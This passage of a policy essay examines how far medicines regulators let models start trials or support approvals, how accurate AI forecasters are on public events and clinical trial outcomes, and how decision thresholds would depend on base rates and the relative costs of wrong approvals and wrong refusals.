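Some smaller medical decisions more closely resemble the river case. In an early trial, researchers often give a low dose to a few volunteers and then decide whether to try a higher one. That decision comes up often, many side effects appear within days or weeks, and blood tests can measure some of them, such as liver damage, against an agreed scale. A forecast could plausibly set the next dose, allowing a small increase when the predicted risk is moderate and none when it is high. It would still be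 of little use for predicting rare injuries, which a few dozen volunteers are unlikely to reveal. For biosimilars, the similarity between the copy and the original is also closer to an agreed quantity. A completely new drug for a slow disease has almost none of the features that made the August forecast usable. Even with those features, the river forecasts ran too high as the climate dried.

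## How far do medicines regulators already let models start trials or support approvals?

In the United States, a company can start testing a new drug in people without the FDA approving the trial. The company sends the agency an application with the results of its animal tests, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the study. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, as long as an ethics committee has approved the trial and the FDA has not blocked it with an order called a clinical hold.

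FDA toxicologists, chemists and doctors spend the 30 days reviewing the application. They can impose a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has provided too little information to judge that risk. If they don't impose a hold in that time, the trial can legally start, whether they found nothing wrong or ran out of time.

When a company wants to run a trial in several European Union member states, one of them, the lead country, writes a scientific assessment for the whole group. Once the assessments are complete, each country has five days to announce its decision. If a country misses the deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes its decision. This is known as tacit authorisation, although a negative conclusion results in a refusal.

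The UK rules in force since April 28, 2026 include a notification route for trials whose risk is close to that of ordinary medical care. An ethics committee must still approve such a trial, but the medicines regulator only checks that it qualifies, without doing a full scientific review. Australia's notification scheme, which Teslo recommends, covers even most first trials in people, though trials of certain high-risk biological products still need the regulator's approval.

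### What a forecast would change

Medicines regulators therefore already allow some activities to go ahead without an official decision. A forecast would mainly change who has to object and by when. Suppose Model M estimates that a trial's risk of serious harm is below the 2% limit. The FDA could let that trial begin on the day the company applies. Reviewers who later found a problem would then have to stop a trial in which people had already taken the drug. If the estimate were above 2%, the rule could impose a hold automatically, and the company would have to persuade an official to lift it.

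The automatic hold would have a larger effect than the automatic permission, because US rules let a trial start without an answer from the FDA only if it hasn't been put on hold. Once a company has responded to all the objections behind a hold, the FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the trial still can't start if the agency misses that deadline. A mistaken forecast could therefore delay a good trial for months, whereas an automatic permission would save at most 30 days.

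Thirty days is also a small part of the time it takes to complete a first trial in people, which FDA (2026) puts at up to two years. In September, the agency announced a pilot to shorten the preparation. Companies will work with outside institutions, such as medical centres and contract research organisations, that advise them on toxicology, trial design and manufacturing. The FDA will review each part of an application as it becomes ready, so companies can fix problems before the 30 days begin. According to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*, the agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by December 18, 2026.

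The pilot relies on earlier human advice. According to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*, the pilot leaves the standards for starting a trial unchanged, and the FDA still decides whether to impose a hold. The agency has suggested that it may later accredit institutions with good scientific judgement. Accreditation would give some outside experts an official standing that no forecasting model has yet.

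### Models that replace a test

Regulators have let a model replace a specific test. In the best-known case, the FDA in 2008 accepted a diabetes simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin dosing. The simulator contains 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each virtual person is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, with settings that vary to reflect differences between patients.

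An engineer connects a dosing algorithm to these virtual patients, gives them simulated meals, and adds realistic errors to the glucose readings. The simulator then shows how often the algorithm lets blood sugar fall dangerously low. Good results can support an application to test the algorithm in people, but FDA reviewers still judge whether the simulated tests were demanding enough and whether the human study is safe to begin.

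This case suits a model because glucose sensors take a reading every few minutes, so a bad prediction can become obvious within hours of the first human test, while doctors are watching and can give the volunteer sugar. A simulator will still miss effects that its builders left out, such as those of exercise or illness, which is a good reason to follow it with a human study. The FDA let the simulator replace animal tests, and animals' blood sugar was already an imperfect guide to people's.

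The ICH M7 guideline gives computer predictions more authority. Regulators and drug companies wrote it through the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical standards for medicines. M7 covers impurities, the traces of other chemicals left over from making a drug. Some of them can damage DNA and so might cause cancer. Laboratories usually check for DNA damage with the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts mutations.

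Under M7, a company can run two prediction programs first. One applies chemists' rules about which molecular structures damage DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company may treat the impurity as being of no mutagenic concern and skip the Ames test. If there is an alert, the company can run the test or keep the impurity below a limit. The standard limit for lifetime use is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of one in 100,000.

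Of the examples here, M7 comes closest to letting a forecast settle a regulatory question. Two negative predictions are enough without laboratory confirmation. Experts still choose suitable programs and can review any result, including a negative one. Their judgment matters most when the programs disagree or have little data on similar molecules. For example, if a chemist notices that the structure behind an alert also appears in the drug itself, and the drug has passed an Ames test, the company can dismiss the alert under M7.

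Drug companies and regulators could accept this because chemists have Ames results for thousands of molecules, and anyone who doubts a prediction can run the test fairly cheaply. But if companies test only the impurities that raise alerts, they will rarely discover a harmful one that both programs missed. Regulators could estimate how often the programs miss one by requiring Ames tests on a small random sample of the impurities that passed.

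A numerical result can also have legal effect in the regulation of AI medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device needs new FDA permission. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what risks they might bring.

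For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain the software for a new type of scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set that the manufacturer didn't use for training. If the updated software passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. This is an automatic trigger, except that it responds to a measured test result rather than a forecast of what will happen to patients. FDA experts decide beforehand whether the test and the 95% threshold are good enough, and the manufacturer's staff run the test and keep the records.

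### Models inside clinical trials

Companies also use models to improve human trials. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, mostly for cancer drugs. Some use AI to select patients, and others use it to predict outcomes or create "digital twins", models of how individual patients would fare.

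*Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts these uses by how much of a trial's data comes from a model. In the most modest use, a model trained on past patients' records gives each new participant a score predicting how they would do without the drug. Researchers still assign people at random to the drug or the comparison treatment and measure what happens. They use the scores only to adjust for differences between patients that would otherwise make the drug's effect harder to see.

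Adjusting for the scores reduces the variance of the estimated drug effect to about (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the actual outcomes. A correlation of 0.3 cuts the variance by 9%, so about 910 patients could provide the same precision as 1,000 without adjustment. In a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial, adjustment reduced the unexplained variation by roughly 9% to 15%. These savings are useful but far too small to replace the trial.

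The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed this method in 2022 for some mid-stage and late-stage trials. This was fairly safe because, as Yang explains, a bad score misses a chance to run the trial with fewer patients but doesn't bias the comparison, as long as researchers finalize the score before they see any outcomes.

The risk is much greater if a model replaces the comparison group. Suppose a model was trained on data from patients treated five years ago, and care has since improved. The model will predict that people without the new drug do worse than they really would, and the difference will look like a benefit of the drug. Without a comparison group, the trial's own data can't reveal this error. Even a model that predicted past patients' outcomes very well could make it.

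Yang also describes a use that would fit easily into an automatic trigger. Partway through a trial, a model simulates the missing results many times and calculates the trial's final outcome each time. The share of simulations in which the drug succeeds is the forecast probability of success. Companies can use these forecasts to plan their next study. But Yang, who works at the drug company AbbVie, treats them as scenarios and wants developers to test the models by forecasting already known trial results from earlier points in those trials. Regulatory precedent is strongest for the simple scores and weaker for models that generate more of the data.

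### Approval on the strength of a prediction

Drug regulators sometimes approve a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients. Ordinary approval in the US requires substantial evidence that a drug works, usually from trials that measure a benefit or a well-established stand-in for one, such as lower blood pressure. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a drug for a serious disease can qualify by improving a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be tumour shrinkage. The company usually has to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail.

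Accelerated approval is the closest existing test of approving medicines based on a predictor. Officials must still judge whether the surrogate is good enough, taking into account how severe the disease is and what other treatments exist, so approval isn't automatic. The law doesn't specify what probability counts as "reasonably likely". One official could honestly use the phrase for a 40% chance of benefit and another for an 80% chance, so nobody can check these judgements for calibration.

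Researchers can at least check how often the predicted benefit appeared. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (JAMA, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff identified 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of these, 46 dated from 2013 to 2017, which left more than five years for confirmatory trials. Those trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%).

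The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. Ten were no longer approved for that use, and seven were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Many conversions relied on another surrogate, progression-free survival, which measures how long patients live without their cancer getting worse.

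The 43% figure doesn't show that the other 26 approvals were mistakes. A drug may help patients in ways its trials were too small or too short to detect, and delaying a cancer's growth can matter to people even if it doesn't lengthen their lives. Even if all 26 were useless, approving the whole group would make sense under the formula for setting thresholds if losing a useful drug were at least 1.3 times as bad as letting through a useless one (26 divided by 20). Many people with a fatal cancer would accept that trade, but healthy people considering a preventive drug probably would not.

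Another reason not to treat 43% as an AI model's likely success rate is that doctors measure tumour shrinkage in patients who have taken the drug. A model that forecasts benefit before the first human trial has no such measurements, although it may combine many kinds of evidence where a surrogate uses one. Whether it can make up for the missing patient data depends on how accurately such models predict trial results.

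Withdrawing a drug that fails also takes longer than approving it. Among the accelerated approvals that eventually failed, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the study period, but patients can still spend years taking a drug whose predicted benefit never appeared. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA clearer powers to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval and to withdraw failed drugs faster. A rule for automatic approval would need a similar safeguard, such as an expiry date that only new evidence from patients could extend.

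Drugs have also been reaching the market with fewer supporting studies. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one. One large trial can be better evidence than several poor ones, so the count alone is a weak measure of quality. But fewer studies give regulators fewer chances to catch a bad prediction before approval.

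### Marks's case against automation

The law professor Mason Marks (2022), in *Automating FDA Regulation*, sees computer simulations as the next step after surrogate endpoints. Both let the FDA rely on predictions where it once wanted actual patient outcomes. He argues that legal scholars have studied how the FDA should regulate AI products but have mostly overlooked how it uses models to regulate other products.

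One of his examples is VICTRE, a simulated trial that the FDA completed in 2018. It used images of 2,986 virtual patients to predict how well a new type of breast imaging would work. He also criticises an FDA study that used molecular modelling to assess compounds in kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, for not discussing how a biased or inaccurate prediction could harm the public.

Marks accepts that simulations could spare volunteers from dangerous experiments, but he worries that they will lower the standard of evidence and hide the influence of industry. A model's results depend on its developers' data and assumptions. A company that supplied either could influence a decision without outsiders noticing, because the public would see only a number that looked scientific.

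The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Marks also discusses, shows why it matters that people can see the basis for a regulator's decision. In 2021, the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced a protein that forms plaques in the brain, which the agency treated as a surrogate, or predictor, of benefit to patients. The FDA's own expert committee had advised against approval, and three advisers resigned in protest. The company gave up the drug in 2024. People could argue about the decision because they knew which prediction the FDA had relied on and which experts had rejected it.

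An automatic rule might well have done no better than the human officials who approved aducanumab, though a supporter of automatic triggers could argue that the officials' decision to ignore the experts shows the weakness of human judgment. If the law had required approval of any drug that cleared enough plaque, aducanumab would have passed, because it did clear plaque. The dispute was about whether clearing plaque helps patients, and the people writing a rule would have had to settle that first.

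Marks's argument is strongest for models that replace evidence from patients and weaker for a case like M7, where a laboratory can check the prediction in days or weeks. He recommends independent boards to judge whether a model is credible, closer scrutiny of the sources of its training data, and a check on whether another method could answer the same question. These conditions make sense even for a model that only advises, and they would be more important if its forecast were binding.

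### Guidance on when to trust a model

The FDA's main attempt to set such conditions is its January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer, then defines the model's "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will accompany it. The company next assesses the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how bad a wrong decision would be. It then plans and runs tests strict enough for that risk, records the results and judges whether the model is adequate.

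One example in the FDA's draft is close to an automatic trigger. A drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home. The FDA rates the model's influence as high because the model alone would determine who stays, and the consequence of a wrong decision as high because someone might have the reaction at home. The draft doesn't forbid this use, but it calls for much stronger evidence than it would if doctors also considered other information.

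So the FDA is open, at least in principle, to a model making an important decision about patients within a trial. But the draft covers evidence that helps the agency reach its own decisions, and has no provision for a model to authorise the trial or approve the drug. It is also still a draft, and even final guidance of this kind doesn't bind companies or the FDA.

In 2026, the FDA and the EMA published joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, which also call for a clear context of use. Yang notes that neither these principles nor the 2025 draft endorses any particular use of digital twins. Both documents give companies a common way to discuss what evidence a model needs, but they don't set a level of accuracy above which a regulator must accept a model's answer.

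### The real-time trials

On April 28, 2026, the FDA announced two trials that send it selected results as they happen. The FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program* describes a mid-stage AstraZeneca trial in mantle cell lymphoma and an early Amgen trial in small cell lung cancer. The agency and each company agreed beforehand on what to report. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm Health, a data company.

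Officials presented this as a way to make decisions much faster. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told reporters that it might be possible to cut the length of a trial by 20%, 30% or even 40%, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. Neither trial has yet shown such a reduction.

The signals in real-time trials are observations, and Makary's examples include a patient who develops a fever or goes into hospital, or a tumour that shrinks (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). FDA staff see these events sooner and still decide what to do about them. But Walsh asked whether the agency could decide with less information, using the signals alone. If it did, the signals would begin to work like surrogate endpoints, and someone would have to show that they predict the full results.

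The lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, support faster decisions but point out that early data often contain mistakes that researchers later correct. They also say it is unclear how the FDA could discuss a safety signal with a company that isn't supposed to know yet which patients received the drug.

They also worry that repeated looks at the data can produce false alarms. If researchers test a useless drug once, using the usual 5% standard, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they look five times at regular intervals and stop as soon as one result passes, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, but they need to plan the correction beforehand.

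A forecast that updates after every patient needs similar care. All forecasts contain some error, so a trigger that fires the first time a forecast crosses a threshold will tend to fire when the error is large. A rule could require the forecast to stay above the threshold for several weeks, as Hanson does for market prices, but the delay could harm patients if the trial has a real safety problem.

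### The early-phase AI pilot

The FDA also asked for comments on a broader pilot in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), which comes closest to official interest in a forecast that starts trials. The agency wants to explore how AI could support better "go/no-go decisions", such as its own decision on whether a first-phase trial may proceed. It describes making those decisions "more informed", so the FDA would still make them.

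None of the guidance or pilots from 2025 and 2026 lets a model decide whether a trial may start or a drug gets approved.

The FDA still has much to work out about the pilot. Its questions include how to measure agreement between decisions made with AI and those made in the traditional way. Agreement is quick to measure, but it only shows that the model can imitate the reviewers. If the reviewers are too cautious about a certain type of drug, a model that agrees with them will be too. The FDA also asks how to tell whether better early decisions lead to fewer failures in late-stage trials, which is a much better test but takes years.

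The FDA's AI pilot for early-phase clinical trials would have lasted only three to six months. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, reports that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, one of almost 240 respondents, thought this seemed too short and couldn't tell what regulatory gap the pilot was meant to close. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, wanted the FDA to distinguish clearly between AI that supports a human decision and AI that makes decisions on its own.

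PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, asked for a person to review any output from the FDA's own AI tools before it influences a regulatory decision. It wanted this safeguard even though the industry would gain from faster permissions, presumably because a company whose trial the FDA has stopped wants a person it can argue with. PhRMA also asked the agency to test and document its tools as carefully as it expects companies to test theirs.

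The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and choose participants in August, but the pilot's current status is unclear. At the end of July, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that Makary and Walsh have both left the agency. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority. The law firm Skadden warns in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) that policies Makary announced through press releases and podcasts are easier to reverse than formal rules. The pilot did appear in the government's official journal, but only as a request for comments, so it created no rights or duties.

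Elsewhere in the government, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, launched a programme called SURPASS on September 30, 2026. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026), it will use digital twins to simulate trials before they begin and develop statistical methods that stay valid however often researchers look at the data. ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials* adds that the programme is supposed to produce evidence that could help regulators accept predictive models.

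## How accurate are forecasters, and how accurate would they have to be?

AI systems can now forecast public events, such as elections and price changes, about as accurately as very good human forecasters. The evidence that they can predict the results of clinical trials is much weaker. The accuracy they would need depends on what share of drugs work and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

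Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing competition on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its organisers grade forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model.

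By July 2026 AI systems had mostly closed the gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute tested whether this system was less accurate than the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with parity, but also with a human lead too small for the competition to detect.

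Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, where looking up past values helps a lot. An early ranking on those questions put 17 AI entries ahead of the superforecasters. Other questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system beat the median superforecaster forecast on these too, the first AI system to do so. The market questions are probably the better guide to how well AI would forecast questions about a new type of drug.

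Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, doesn't accept the comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he points out that the human forecasts are two years old and that today's AI systems are answering entirely different questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on the new questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Hatch has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objection is sound. He wants people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

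The forecasting site Metaculus has already run a contest close to the one Hatch wants. In early 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems on 99 shared questions. Metaculus chose the AI team by performance on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. The AI team scored −1.25 points per question, where zero means a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03.

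The next round was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −0.26, and the difference was far from statistically significant. But a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so only the best systems come close to the professionals. Hatch would also object that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment superforecasters.

AI systems have also done well in open contests. They took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours. In the spring cup, the best AI system, developed by Preseen, had come third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, cautions that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head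 tests. The cup also lasts only about four months, while some drug effects take years to appear.

Regulators would usually need conditional forecasts, which are harder than the ones these contests test. To decide whether a trial may start, for example, they need to know what will happen to the volunteers *if* it starts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in late 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff told Scott Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They are preparing a new test.

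Researchers are also testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The closest equivalent in medicine is a randomised trial, which forecast-based approval would be designed to avoid.

Abaluck's proposed trigger for frontier AI would also tend to set off a pause too late if forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have done so year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

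### Predicting how a trial will turn out

Researchers have also built models specifically for clinical trials. A well-known one, HINT, is a neural network that combines a drug's chemical structure with information about the disease and the trial's design. Its developers trained it on older trials and tested it on later ones. *AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success* (Grigolon, Lima et al., 2025) reports its F1 scores as 0.66 for phase 1 trials, 0.62 for phase 2 and 0.84 for phase 3.

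F1 combines precision, the share of predicted successes that actually succeed, with the share of actual successes that the model correctly predicts. It runs from 0 to 1. A model with no predictive skill can get a high F1 if most trials succeed, so a score of 0.84 may be less impressive than it sounds. By Teslo's figures, 57.8% of phase 3 trials succeed, so predicting success every time would give an F1 of about 0.73. That baseline would be higher in a dataset with a larger share of successes, and Grigolon and colleagues warn that trial registries overrepresent successes.

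Grigolon and colleagues also review TrialBench, a collection of 23 datasets for training and testing such models. Models using it reached an F1 above 0.95 for predicting whether patients would drop out and about 0.93 for serious adverse events, but below 0.50 for approval. The adverse-event score may not show that a model can help decide whether a trial may start, because in large trials somebody often ends up in hospital whatever the drug does. If 87% of trials recorded a serious adverse event, a model that predicted one for every trial would also score 0.93.

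*A Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trial Risk Assessment* (Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues, 2025) covered 142 studies and found a similar mix of high scores and weak tests. Some models reached an AUROC of 96%, which means that, given one case where the event happened and one where it didn't, the model assigns the higher risk to the case where it happened 96% of the time. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so halving all its probabilities would leave the score unchanged but could move many drugs across a legal threshold. Few studies tested their models on future cases. Of the 55 safety studies, 45 weren't specific to any trial phase. Many of the 55 predicted only whether a compound was toxic to some organ, but a permission rule needs the risk at a particular dose in a particular group of volunteers.

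Language models are harder to test because their training data may include the answers. A model trained in 2025 could have learned the result of a 2019 trial from a news story, so asking it to predict that trial partly tests its memory. *DeepImagine* (2026) argues that earlier trial benchmarks probably contain many such cases. Splitting the trials by date, as HINT's developers did, works for a model that learns only from the older trials, but not for a language model trained on much of what has been published online since.

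*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest designed to avoid this. Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window, and the organisers count only trials whose first results become public during it. Finding those trials takes a lot of work, because early results can appear in a company's financial report or a blog post long before they reach the official registry. To check their automated search, the researchers investigated 50 of the selected trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each. They found possible early results for only one, in a blurry photo of a conference poster that the trial's lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn.

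The researchers have also published two sets of past questions. The "winter" set covers trials with no public results by January 31, 2025, and the "summer" set covers trials with none by August 31, 2025. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right, so random guessing scores about 50%. "Endpoint" questions are about whether a trial met a stated goal, and "superiority" questions are about whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison.

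| Model | Endpoint, winter (%) | Endpoint, summer (%) | Superiority, winter (%) | Superiority, summer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.5 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| Simple neural network | 72.3 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 67.6 |
| o3-mini | 70.2 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |

All the models did better than chance, but none came close to reliably predicting trial results. On the summer endpoint questions, the random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, beat all three large language models. The language models did better on superiority. Giving them the results of about 15 similar past trials often improved their predictions slightly but sometimes made them worse. In one case, a smaller model found a comparable earlier trial but missed that the new trial was enrolling the patients the earlier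 one had excluded.

Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on data up to August 2025, so it may have seen some of the winter answers. It ranked higher among the models on the winter questions than on the summer ones, which the researchers cite as a reason to test models on questions whose answers they can't have seen. That precaution is right, but this evidence for it is weak. On endpoint questions, Opus dropped 22 points between the two sets, while GPT-5, which they don't suspect of having seen the answers, dropped 19, so the summer questions may have been harder. The winter set also had only about 80 endpoint questions and the summer set 145, so some of the change could be due to chance.

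These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The first live round closed on May 31, 2026, with results due in September. A rule with a threshold depends on the models being calibrated, but the researchers asked them for the most likely answer, not a probability, so the published scores can't show whether they are.

### Predicting the regulator's decision

The most impressive results come from a different task, predicting drug approvals from published trial reports. In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval Based on Phase III Oncology Clinical Trial Publications* (2026), Fuerte, Kim and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the reports of 208 late-stage cancer trials and had them predict whether the FDA approved the drug. The models identified all 79 approvals. The better one, GPT-5-mini with FDA guidance to consult, was also right about 92.3%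 of the other 129 trials and wrongly predicted approval for about ten.

These models' predictions used the trial results, including how much longer patients lived. The FDA uses the same information, so it isn't surprising that the predictions often matched its decisions. A forecast made after the trial results are in could save the FDA some reviewing time, but it couldn't replace the trial.

The models may also have recalled some of the answers from their training data. All the trials began between 1990 and 2021, and a language model's training data probably includes which well-known cancer drugs won approval. Fuerte and colleagues told the models to use only the text of each report, but that instruction can't erase what a model learned in training, and they report no check for this in their conference abstract. They could test for it with drugs that the FDA ruled on after the models' training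 data ended.

Even a flawless version of this model would predict only what the FDA does, not whether a drug helps patients. It would have predicted the approval of aducanumab, for example, and the accelerated approval of many cancer drugs whose benefit later trials didn't confirm. If its forecasts replaced the FDA's decisions, the model's developers would have no new decisions to test it against, and the model would keep applying the agency's old standards and repeating its mistakes.

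A rule meant to protect patients should therefore use a model that forecasts patient outcomes. These outcomes take longer to observe than approval, and researchers often disagree about them, which is probably why predicting approval is so popular.

### How a model can be 89% accurate and usually wrong about its picks

A model can have a high accuracy score and still be wrong about most of the drugs it recommends. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drug candidates work, and a model has 80% sensitivity, meaning it recommends 80% of the drugs that work, and 90% specificity, meaning it rejects 90% of those that don't. It would classify 89% of the candidates correctly, but 90 of the 170 drugs it recommends would not work.

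| | Works | Doesn't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model rejects it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 890 of the 1,000 candidates, or 89%, but rejecting every candidate would be right 90% of the time. Only 80 of the 170 drugs the model flags work, so if a rule approved every flagged drug, most of its approvals would be wrong.

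For 90% of the flagged drugs to work, the model could flag only about nine useless ones along with the 80 good ones, which would require a specificity of 99%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine out of ten false alarms.

The same model would do much better among drugs that had passed two phases of trials. If 57.8% of those drugs worked, about 92% of the ones it flagged would work. Most of the improvement comes from the earlier trials, which have removed many bad drugs, so a regulator who used the model to skip those trials would lose that improvement.

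The best language models in the CT Open results had a balanced accuracy of about 74% on the summer superiority questions. If their sensitivity and specificity were both 74%, and 10% of all candidate drugs worked, only 24% of the drugs they flagged as effective would work. At the third-phase success rate, about 80% would. This is only an illustration, because the questions concern single measurements within trials, not whole drugs. A calibrated model could also identify a few unusually promising drugs even if its average performance was mediocre.

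### Deriving the threshold

The threshold formula given earlier used the probability of harm. For approvals, it is easier to start from *p*, the chance that the product is good. If *H* is the loss from wrongful permission and *D* the loss from wrongful refusal, permitting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H* and refusing has one of *pD*. Permission is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *D*).

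Suppose approving a bad drug is nine times as bad as refusing a good one. Then *H* = 9, *D* = 1 and the threshold is 0.90. If a model forecasts a 0.93 probability that the drug is good, the rule approves it.

Now suppose the model's forecast of 0.93 was too optimistic, and an accurate forecast would have been 0.85. Approval then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, while refusal has an expected loss of 0.85. An error of eight percentage points has led the rule to approve when it should have refused. The same error would not have changed the decision if it had turned 0.60 into 0.68, because both are below the threshold of 0.9. Forecasts used in an automatic rule therefore need to be most accurate near the threshold.

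A Brier score would barely reflect an error of eight percentage points. A forecast of 0.93 when the true chance is 0.85 worsens the expected score by only 0.0064, the square of 0.08. That is about a third of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI model in October 2025. A system with an excellent average score could still make errors this large often enough to matter to a regulator.

The right threshold also varies by disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict drug trials should be. By the usual standard, a trial has a 2.5% chance of finding that a useless drug works. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm from approving a bad drug against the harm from rejecting a good one, then looked for the error rate with the lowest expected harm.

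For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found the best error rate was about 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which people often live with for many years, it was about 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard. They did the calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, so it wouldn't be hard to write different thresholds into a rule, though it would be harder to get people to agree on the losses.

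These error rates differ from *p*. A 25% error rate means that a quarter of useless drugs pass the trial, but the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs entering the trial work. If half of them work, and the trial detects 80% of those, about 76% of the drugs that pass will work. If only a tenth work, the figure falls to 26%. A very permissive standard for pancreatic cancer makes more sense when earlier trials have removed most of the useless drugs.

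Some outcomes may be too unpredictable for any forecaster to reach 0.90. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander makes a rough guess that, for an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, the best possible AI would on average give a probability between 54% and 62%. He bases this on comparisons with sports, films and chess, not on data about drugs. But if drug trials are similarly unpredictable, a perfectly calibrated model would rarely reach 0.90, and the rule would reject nearly every drug. Lowering the threshold to get more approvals would mean approving more bad drugs.

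### Waiting for more evidence

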